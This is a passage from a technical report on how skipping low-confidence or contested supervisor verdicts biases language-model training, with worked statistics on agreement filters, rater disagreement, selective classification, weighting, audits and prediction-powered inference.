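For example, a group might contain eight answers to one question, with each answer's advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean. (Yue and Vance also divided by the standard deviation, which changes the advantages' sizes but not their signs.) The judge has low confidence that the right answer is right and high confidence that any wrong answer is wrong.

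| Group | Treatment of the doubted right answers | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 1 "I don't know" | Scored as failures | −0.06 | – | +0.44 |
| 7 right, 1 "I don't know" | Masked | no update | – | 0 |
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Scored as failures | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.44 |
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Masked | no update | −0.17 | +0.33 |

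In the first group, masking removes the whole push towards refusing. Llama gave the right capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, and with masking, questions like that one would have taught it nothing about when to refuse. In the second group, most of that push remains. Masking removes the rewards for right answers but keeps those for wrong ones, so "I don't know" has the highest reward of the answers that are left. This is selection on the label, and it could teach a model to stop answering a category of questions even if the judge never marks a right answer in that category wrong. Dropping the whole prompt whenever the judge doubts an answer would avoid this, but the model would then learn nothing from the category.

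Dropping whole prompts would also lose less than it might seem to. Yue and Vance found that a stricter threshold makes a judge's verdicts depend more on the question and less on the particular answer. The share of the variation in verdicts that lay between questions rose from 72% at a threshold of 0.5 to 87% at the strictest one. With a judge like this, most doubtful answers belong to questions with other doubtful answers, so masking them one by one comes close to dropping the whole prompt.

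If the former states were left out of training, the model's treatment of them would depend on what it learned from other questions. It might extend what it learned from present-day capitals, where the judge rewarded most right answers, or it might extend a habit of refusing obscure questions. The runs with hand-set verdicts hint at the second effect, because Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals even when the grader rewarded all twelve training answers about them. But every other rejection in those runs still counted as a failure, which pushed the model towards refusing in general. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with doubtful verdicts skipped, so it's unknown how far the model would still treat former states as a separate category.

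## What skipping teaches about contested questions and minority views

When a developer skips a hard question, the model loses evidence about the right answer. For a contested question, the main concern is whose views remain in the training data, because filters that keep only agreed or confident verdicts tend to leave too few minority views.

### How an agreement filter enlarges a majority

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. A developer asks $n$ independent raters and keeps the pair only if they all agree. The chance of keeping it, and the share of kept pairs that favour A, are

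$$\text{kept} = p^n + (1-p)^n, \qquad \text{share for A} = \frac{p^n}{p^n + (1-p)^n}.$$

The table gives the results for five raters. For comparison, the second column shows how often a simple majority of the five favours the larger side when the developer drops nothing.

| Split in the population | Majority of five favours the larger side | Pairs kept if all five must agree | Kept pairs that favour the larger side |
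|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 59% | 6.9% | 73% |
| 70 to 30 | 84% | 17% | 98.6% |
| 90 to 10 | 99% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all $n$ raters agree raises the odds in favour of A to the power $n$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of those odds, so with five raters, a reward model trained on the kept pairs learns a gap five times too large. For the 55–45 split, the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0. Hiring more raters makes the distortion worse if the developer still requires unanimity. With ten raters, only 0.3% of the 55–45 pairs survive, and 88% of those favour the majority's choice.

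This filter selects on the label, though it seems to remove contested questions. On a 70–30 question, it keeps a vote only if the other four raters agree, which happens 24% of the time for a vote on the larger side and 0.8% of the time for one on the smaller side. The distortion arises because the same five votes determine both whether to keep the pair and how to label it. If the developer used five raters to decide whether to keep the pair and a sixth to label it, the kept labels on a 55–45 question would still split 55 to 45.

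Even then, the filter would change the mix of questions. If the data starts with equal numbers of the three kinds in the table, the filter keeps 59% of the most lopsided questions and 6.9% of the most divided ones, which split 55–45. The 55–45 questions' share of the data falls from a third to 8%.

The arithmetic also assumes that the raters are a fair sample of the people whose views matter. If 70% of the developer's raters hold a view that only 45% of users share, 98.6% of the kept labels will still favour that view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful labelling work may also shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, which checks on agreement would miss. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no data yet.

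### Why raters disagree

An agreement filter would do less harm if most disagreement came from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of answer comparisons, using every rater's individual verdict. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

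The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
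| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect length, complexity or an unclear prompt, rather than raters' mistakes. Raters therefore often disagree about mundane things, such as whether a question about necklaces deserves 53 words or 356, as well as about moral questions.

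The 75% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of lasting differences in taste. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the raters, and when three of the researchers labelled the same examples, they agreed only moderately (kappa about 0.6). Even when two answers differ in length, raters can disagree because one rater read carelessly.

Experts disagree in consistent ways too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well they kept appropriate boundaries, and another gave 163 of those a 2. The two experts were applying different standards, since random errors would not produce that pattern. Dropping the cases on which they disagree would remove nearly all the evidence that a second standard exists.

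### Reward models and judges that take a side

A confidence threshold can skip divided cases only if the supervisor's confidence is lower on them. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the two datasets and tested whether a small score gap identified pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority verdict didn't help.

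A single score per answer can't show whether raters are indifferent or divided. The right gap between two answers' scores is zero both when all raters find the answers equally good and when half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge that could declare a tie picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and in 76% of the pairs on which they strongly disagreed. A developer who skips only the judge's ties would therefore keep a slightly larger share of the strongly divided pairs than of the agreed ones. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favored compliance, choosing the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

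As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues test a reward model that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each answer's reward, where the variance represents differences between people. The difference between two answers' rewards therefore has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits the predicted share of each verdict to the raters' actual verdicts.

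For example, suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split equally between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

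This model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as ordinary ones, and its AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but a filter with an AUROC of 0.65 would still miss many divided pairs and drop many that annotators agreed on. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a language model with the new rewards. A developer who does should not treat this variance as ignorance, because a pessimistic reward that subtracted it would steer the model away from anything that divides people.

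### Who disagrees

If dissent were spread evenly across the population, an agreement filter would not remove any group's opinions more than another's. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dissent is spread this way in harm ratings of AI-generated images. Its 637 raters, recruited in equal-sized groups by gender, age and ethnicity, together gave each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs 20 to 30 or more ratings.

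The average differences were modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. But modest differences can change a small panel's verdict. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores. Among the 450 images that involved stereotypes or hate, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters reliably flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed as safe.

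They also compared three existing checks: raters trained in a safety policy and two automatic classifiers. The table shows what a developer would keep if it required all three to agree.

| Kind of image | Images | All three say safe | All three say unsafe | Kept images labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes or hate | 450 | 307 | 16 | 95% |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 | 69% |
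| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 | 81% |

Each of the three checks missed a large share of the images involving stereotypes or hate that the diverse raters judged harmful. Agreement among the checks that such an image is safe is therefore weak evidence that it is, yet a model trained on the cases where the checks agree would get nineteen safe labels for every unsafe one. The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary data, because the researchers chose images on which the policy raters had disagreed.

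### Confidence thresholds and groups

Confidence thresholds can also treat groups unequally when every case has a right answer. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied already trained classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. They used five datasets in which a misleading feature usually appears with the right label, so a classifier does badly on the group where the two don't appear together.

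| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as the classifier answers less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rises at times, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Medical devices | Rises at times, falls at others |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises at times, falls at others |
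| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the classifier answered only the half of the questions it was surest about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes all margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of margins at or below $m$, the accuracy on what remains is

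$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group's average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Cases kept at $\tau = 1$ | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold for answering increases accuracy on a group's remaining examples if the classifier is right at least half the time on that group before it skips any, and lowers it otherwise. On CelebA, the classifier was wrong about most blond men, and it was wrong more often when it was more confident.

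They then trained classifiers to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst. These classifiers had similar accuracy across groups when they answered everything. Raising the threshold improved the worst group's accuracy at a rate close to the others', although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the result, because the shape of each group's margin distribution also matters, but the training made those shapes more alike.

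When the supervisor is an AI judge or another classifier, this result applies directly to its labels. A threshold on the judge's confidence can make the training labels more accurate on average but less accurate for some group. It also leaves fewer labels for groups on which the judge performs poorly, as the third column shows. But the experiments don't measure what a new model learns from the filtered labels. They also measure accuracy against a right answer, so the theory applies to a contested question only if the developer first decides to count the majority view as right.

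### When the learner fills the gaps

Research on self-training gives some evidence about that next step. In self-training, a model labels new examples and then learns from those labels. FixMatch, a well-known method for images, keeps a label only if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold.

*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that pseudo-labels are skewed towards some classes even when the classes are equally common in the data. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and training on those labels reinforced the mistake. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, assigned more than 3,500 images to one ImageNet class, three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse. The paper's correction tracks the model's average predicted probability $\hat p$ for each class and subtracts $\lambda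 \log \hat p$ from that class's score before choosing a label, which makes the model less likely to choose labels it already predicts often.

Rare labels can be more trustworthy than their confidence suggests, which a single threshold for all classes does not take into account. *CReST* (2021) reports that self-training methods are usually right when they assign an image to a rare class. It improves these methods by adding a larger share of rare-class labels than of common-class labels to the training set.

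In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) measured which groups gain from the resulting training. For each group, they divided the improvement from self-labelled data by the improvement that true labels would have brought. A negative ratio means the group ended up worse off. In one experiment, models learned to detect toxic comments, and the groups were toxic and harmless comments that mentioned Asian, Black, Latin or White people.

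| Training data | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Groups made worse off, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 true labels, groups unbalanced | −14% | 29% | 3 |
| 400 true labels, balanced | −11% | 34% | 2 |
| 400 true labels, all data balanced | −7% | 41% | 1 |
| 800 true labels, all data balanced | 4% | 25% | 0 |

Across the image and text tasks tested, groups on which the model was already accurate tended to gain most. The cause is the model's own labels rather than the threshold itself, since some of the methods tested keep uncertain labels. For language model developers, the risk is greatest where the model's own answer replaces a skipped verdict. On a contested question, that answer is likely to be the view the model already favours, and training on it makes the model more one-sided without any new evidence.

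### Skipping contested questions to avoid taking sides

Developers may skip contested questions on principle, as well as to remove noise. A few dozen paid raters have no special authority to decide whether a joke about a funeral is in good taste, and a model trained on their judgment applies it to every user. Skipping also loses little, because one vote on a question that splits raters 55–45 provides only about a hundredth as much information as a clean label.

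The main objection to skipping a contested question is that the trained model will still answer it, partly from what it learned in pretraining. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, models that have only learned to continue text already reflect, to some extent, the opinions in that text. People who write a lot online are not a fair sample of the public, so skipping the question still favours some views over others.

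A model's answers to skipped questions also depend on what it learns from other questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the spread of answers that Americans gave to survey questions. In one experiment, Jo trained it on a single topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training on almost any topic brought the model's answers on the others closer to the public's. For example, training on politics clearly changed its answers about trust in institutions. If this holds for other kinds of training, a developer who skips religion but trains on politics and gender still shapes what the model says about religion.

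A defender of skipping can accept that the model will have some default whatever the developer does. Skipping only keeps the raters' verdicts on that question from influencing it further. Training on a narrow majority could strengthen an existing lean, and the developer can measure the default and correct it later if it is unacceptable.

This reply holds only under two conditions. First, the developer has to measure the default, because otherwise there is no reason to think it fair. Second, the filter has to remove whole questions rather than individual labels. A developer who keeps only the labels on which five raters agree still takes a side in a 70–30 dispute, because nearly every label that survives favors the majority.

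### Learning the whole distribution of views

Another position is to keep every verdict and teach the model how opinion divides. In Jo's main experiment, the model learned from about 1,050 of a set of 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_x \sum_v P(v \mid x) \log Q(v \mid x),$$

where $P$ is the share of respondents who chose answer $v$ to question $x$, and $Q$ is the probability the model gives it. This loss is lowest when the two match. On questions held out from training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell to 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model over the whole dataset. (The measure counts how far probability has to move along the scale of answers.)

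But the training seems to have changed little outside the multiple-choice format. Jo had the models write free-form answers to eight questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between the trained model and the original. The trained model also lost accuracy on most topics of a general-knowledge test. The model was small, so these side effects may not carry over to larger ones, but the experiment doesn't show that matching survey answers makes a chatbot represent the public's views in conversation.

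It is also not obvious that a chatbot should give each view as often as people hold it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes this goal from covering the range of views people hold and from following a perspective the user specifies. A model that matches a 55–45 split might give one view to 55% of users and the opposite view to the rest, so each user would hear only one side. Covering both views in one answer would serve most users better. A chatbot also shouldn't give a dangerous reply 10% of the time just because 10% of people find it acceptable.

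A good match overall can also hide large errors. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A, and the groups are the same size. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts 50% overall, which is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Finding such errors takes many raters per question. With five raters, the estimate of a 55–45 split has a standard error of 22 percentage points. DICES-990, a dataset of safety judgements described in *SimBench* (2025), averages 72 responses per question, which reduces the error to about 6 points. Splitting those responses among several groups increases the error for each group.

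### Writing a policy for contested cases

A developer can instead decide openly how the model should behave when people disagree, and train it to do that. Zhang and colleagues mention rules such as asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous, or refusing whenever any user believes the model should refuse. A written rule applies equally to everyone, and critics can read and object to it.

Skipping contested questions doesn't make the developer neutral. A rule of refusing whenever anyone objects gives the most cautious people a veto, and its effect depends on how many people the developer asks. If 10% of people consider a request unsafe, a panel of five will include at least one of them 41% of the time, and a panel of twenty will 88% of the time. Rules also require someone to foresee the kinds of cases they cover.

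The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified suggest where rules fit best. Refusals need a consistent standard, but when a prompt is ambiguous, the model should ask the user what they meant. Length and technical level are better set by the user's stated preference than by one rule for all. A disagreement caused by an undetected error isn't a contested case, and a better supervisor can resolve it.

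A policy can also conflict with the other verdicts in training. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which an AI judge scores answers to real requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. On six ambiguous prompts, one of the models asked the user for clarification, and it lost on five. Training on such a judge's verdicts will push a model away from a policy of refusing or asking for clarification. A developer who wants to keep that policy has to skip the judge's verdicts on the cases it covers, however confident the judge is.

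## Finding and correcting the gaps that skipping leaves

To find the gaps that skipping leaves, a developer needs a log of what the training program skipped. Keeping the log takes little effort if it starts before training, but reconstructing it afterwards is hard.

### What to log

For every case, kept or skipped, the log should record the prompt, the answer, the kind of case, and the supervisor's verdict and confidence, because the developer needs both groups to compute coverage by kind. For skipped cases, it should also record the reason for skipping, such as low confidence or an answer that hit the length limit. With the threshold of 0.8, coverage in the batch of 1,000 was 95% for routine cases, 20% for hard ones and 5% for contested ones. Training doesn't use the verdicts on skipped cases, but the developer needs them to tell whether the threshold removed more acceptances than rejections.

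Measuring coverage by kind reveals a gap only if the kinds are narrow enough. A single "geography" category would have hidden the fact that Yue and Vance's models stopped naming the capitals of former states. Automatic grouping can also leave many prompts out. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) clustered 5,000 prompts by meaning and found 18 topics, but 2,442 prompts fitted none of them and were left out of the analysis. A developer should track unclassified prompts as a separate kind, since supervisors are probably less sure about unusual prompts.

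### Checks before, during and after training

Before training, the developer can give the supervisor answers known to be right and count how many of each kind it accepts, rejects and skips. Yue and Vance suggest using either answers that the untrained model gives in nearly all its samples or answers that someone has audited. Audited answers are safer, because a model can be consistently wrong.

In their experiments, this count was a useful warning. Students lost no more than 12% of the category about former states when their judges rejected at most two of its twelve right training answers, but between 28% and 98% when the judges rejected seven or more. Judges also rejected 62% of Llama's reliable right answers about which country a place is in, and the students they trained refused 83% of such questions, compared with 3% for students trained with the answer key.

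Answer keys need the same check. On one of the three question sets, the key compared answers with short reference strings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general.

During training, the developer should track the share of outputs that go unjudged, broken down by the kind of output and the reason it went unjudged. This share should be measured on a fixed set of prompts, so that changes in it reflect changes in the model rather than in the mix of prompts. With 32 prompts and eight answers to each, a share of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the answers are independent. The real error is larger because doubtful answers cluster on particular prompts. A trend over many training steps is therefore better evidence of a real change than a jump at one step.

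After training, the developer should break accuracy and refusals down by type of question. If a category makes up 2% of the test questions and the model used to answer 90% of it correctly, getting none of it right lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points, which a small gain elsewhere can hide. In one of Yue and Vance's comparisons, Llama scored about as well with a moderately strict judge as with a lenient one. It refused only 26% of ordinary questions, but it refused 42% of questions about the former-state capitals it knew.

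A few questions per category will reveal whether the model has lost one entirely. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% takes about 60 questions per category before training and another 60 afterwards, or fewer if the developer asks the same questions both times. If the model refuses more often after training, making it answer anyway shows whether it has lost the knowledge or is only withholding it.

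### Auditing a random sample

These checks show where the gaps are, but not how good the skipped verdicts were. For that, the developer sends a random sample of skipped cases to the best supervisor available. If a share $e$ of the cases has some fault, a sample of $n$ contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-e)^n$, so a 95% chance of finding one requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}.$$

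| Share of skipped cases with the fault | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This calculation is most useful for finding a specific fault, such as passing proofs that omit a special case. It is less useful for mistakes in general, because the supervisor was wrong on about 40% of the skipped hard cases, so almost any sample will contain some. Estimating that 40% to within 10 percentage points takes 93 audits if the pool is very large, but only 59 if it has 160 cases.

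The developer should sample each kind of skipped case separately, because a random 50 of the 290 would include only about six routine ones. Contested cases need several raters each, since a single expert's verdict can't measure disagreement.

The auditor's mistakes matter most where the supervisor is accurate. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 3% of the routine verdicts it was sure about, and the auditor is independently wrong on 5%. They will disagree on nearly 8% of these cases, and the auditor will be wrong in most of those disagreements. Rechecking the disputed cases takes little work and removes much of this error.

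### Weighting the kept cases

The developer can also try to correct the training data without new verdicts. Inverse-probability weighting gives each kept case a weight of one divided by its chance of being kept, so that the kept cases make up for similar ones that were skipped.

| Kind of case | All | Kept | Weight | Weighted total | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 1.05 | 700 | 737 |
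| Hard | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Contested | 100 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The weighted data have the original mix of questions, but unequal weights make any average noisier. If all the verdicts are equally reliable, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{3737} \approx 268,$$

down from 710. Five contested cases account for more than half of the sum in the denominator. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample to about 460, but leaves contested cases with under 3% of the total weight instead of 10%.

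Weighting works only if the kept cases of each kind resemble the skipped ones. In this batch they don't, because the threshold kept the verdicts most likely to be right. The supervisor was right on 88.3% of all cases, routine and hard. It was right on 96.2% of the kept cases, and weighting lowers that figure only to 94.2%. Weighting corrects the shortage of hard cases, but the 40 hard cases that were kept are still the ones that were easiest for the supervisor.

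Weights may also have little effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence deep networks early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can fit all its training examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in small image classifiers. A network that already classifies every example correctly can improve little on the heavily weighted ones.

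*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that researchers had seen the effect of weights fade only with losses whose tails shrink exponentially, such as the usual $-\log\sigma(d)$. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters preserves more of the effect. Developers who fine-tune a language model for only a pass or two may therefore benefit more from weights, but they should still check accuracy on each kind of example.

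### Missing at random, or not

Statisticians distinguish three ways data go missing. If a developer drops a random tenth of all verdicts, the data are missing completely at random, and the remaining verdicts are still a fair sample. If the developer drops all proofs longer than two pages, the data are missing at random, a confusing name for data whose absence depends only on things the developer has recorded. Data are missing not at random if their absence still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for everything recorded.

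With $R=1$ for a kept case, $Y$ for the fact the developer wants to know and $K$ for the kind of case, weighting by kind requires

$$P(R=1 \mid Y, K) = P(R=1 \mid K).$$

Among cases of the same kind, whether the developer keeps a case must be independent of $Y$. The developer can't confirm this from the kept data, because a test would need the values of $Y$ in the skipped cases. Every kind must also have a non-zero chance of being kept, because otherwise some kinds would have no kept cases to weight.

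The condition fails when the verdict affects whether an example is skipped. In the earlier example, the supervisor accepted 100 hard answers and rejected 100, and the threshold kept 10 acceptances and 30 rejections. A weight of 5 turns these into 50 and 150, so acceptances still make up only 25%. If the log includes the skipped verdicts, the developer can instead weight acceptances by 10 and rejections by 3.33, which restores the even split. But the 10 acceptances that the supervisor found easy then also represent the 90 that it doubted, and only an audit can show how many of those 90 were right.

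Morandi and Viswanathan measured how inaccurate weighting by topic can be. They took about 10,000 answers with quality scores from GPT-4 and counted 62.5% of them as satisfactory. They then hid most of the scores to imitate users who seldom leave feedback. Response rates differed by topic, and in most runs dissatisfied users also responded more often. The table gives each method's error, in percentage points, in estimating the 62.5%.

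| Dissatisfied users respond | Plain average | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as satisfied ones | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting was almost exact when only the topic affected who responded, but it removed only about a third of the error when satisfaction also affected who responded.

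More elaborate models didn't help on their own, because the counts fit too many explanations. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. We would see those counts if 30% of users were satisfied and everyone responded 10% of the time. We would also see them if 75% were satisfied, with satisfied users responding 4% of the time and dissatisfied ones 28%. The last column comes from a model that assumes satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about 2.5 times as often. Its estimates are better, but at the "up to 10 times" setting its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%.

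Missing feedback also isn't negative feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on actions such as copying an answer. They estimate both the chance $y$ that the user liked the answer and the chance $t$ that this kind of answer prompts the user to act. The probability that a user liked an answer without copying it is then

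$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}.$$

If $y$ is 70% and $t$ is 50% for factual questions, there is a 54% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. For casual conversation, which people rarely copy, $t$ might be 5%, and the chance is 69%. The method is unbiased if the estimates of $y$ and $t$ are right, but the number of copies alone can't determine them, because a 70% chance that users like an answer and a 50% chance that they copy it if they do produce as many copies as the reverse.

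### Selective labels

In many settings, earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this selective-labels problem with a lender whose loan officers approve or deny applications. Repayment records show whether an AI system would have been right to deny a loan that an officer approved, but there are no such records for loans that the system would have approved and the officer denied.

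Without further assumptions, the developer can only estimate a range for the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the developer knows that 34 of the 40 verdicts kept from the 200 hard cases are right, and knows nothing about the other 160. The supervisor's accuracy on the hard cases is then between 17% and 97%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single estimates only if data are missing at random given the recorded facts and every type of case has some chance of being labeled. The first assumption is doubtful when the decision-maker saw something that nobody recorded. This can happen with human raters, because a "skip" button doesn't record what led to the decision. The assumption is easier to defend when a developer skips by a fixed threshold, since the log contains the confidence that determined each decision.

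*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case left unlabeled by one decision-maker might have been labeled by another. A developer with several judges can similarly look for cases that one judge skipped and another was sure about, though this recovers little if the judges are unsure about the same cases.

Randomly auditing the skipped cases avoids this problem. If the developer audits 40 of the 160 skipped hard cases, each audited case gets a weight of 4 and each of the 40 kept cases gets a weight of 1. The effective sample size for hard cases is then about 59, compared with 40 when the developer uses only the kept cases and weights them by 5. The kept cases also no longer need to resemble the skipped ones, because the audited cases are a random sample of those skipped.

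### Correcting for chosen samples

Developers who use querying rules choose which cases to send to a better supervisor, so the new verdicts over-represent difficult cases. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. For the $m$-th of $M$ cases chosen from a pool of $N$, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

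where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked that case. Purely random choice gives every case a weight of 1. Suppose a developer picks 40 of the 160 skipped hard cases. If the first was twice as likely to come up as under random choice, its weight is 0.62. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.75.

The proof requires every remaining case to have some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the most uncertain case breaks this requirement, but the developer can fix this by sometimes choosing a case at random. If the rule can never select some cases, the weighted estimate counts their loss as zero. When those cases make up a quarter of the pool and their average loss is 0.5, the estimate is 0.125 too low.

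Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved simple linear models but slightly worsened neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Choosing hard cases makes the measured loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low, and for the networks these two errors partly cancelled. The researchers recommend the weights for evaluating a model, where overfitting to the chosen cases is no longer a concern. A developer should use them to estimate error rates from queried cases, but be more careful about using them in training.

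### Combining AI verdicts with a few human ones

Expert audits are expensive, while an AI judge can label everything. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge for volume and people to measure its bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{AI only}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{both}} (Z_j - \lambda g_j),$$

where $g_j$ is the judge's verdict, $Z_j$ the human one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

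For example, an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People also check 200 other answers chosen at random. The judge passes 72% of these, and the people pass 60%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $70 + (60 - 72) = 58\%$. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the answers, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the human verdicts alone. The best $\lambda$, about 0.63, reduces it to 2.8, which is about what 300 human verdicts alone would give.

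The saving therefore depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that a judge's quality usually varies between cases, and that adding its predictions where it is poor can make the estimate worse. This is a reason to choose $\lambda$ separately for each kind of case, but the choice is unreliable when there are only a few human labels per kind. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses this by using human labels from related tasks to recalibrate the predictions for each task. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions carry no information.

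The simple formula assumes that people checked a random sample. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, drop that assumption by combining the formula with inverse-probability weights. They rank language models from human comparisons, choosing each new pair of models based on earlier results. A better judge reduces how much random sampling they need, and in simulations the method cut costs by up to 53%. But they prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

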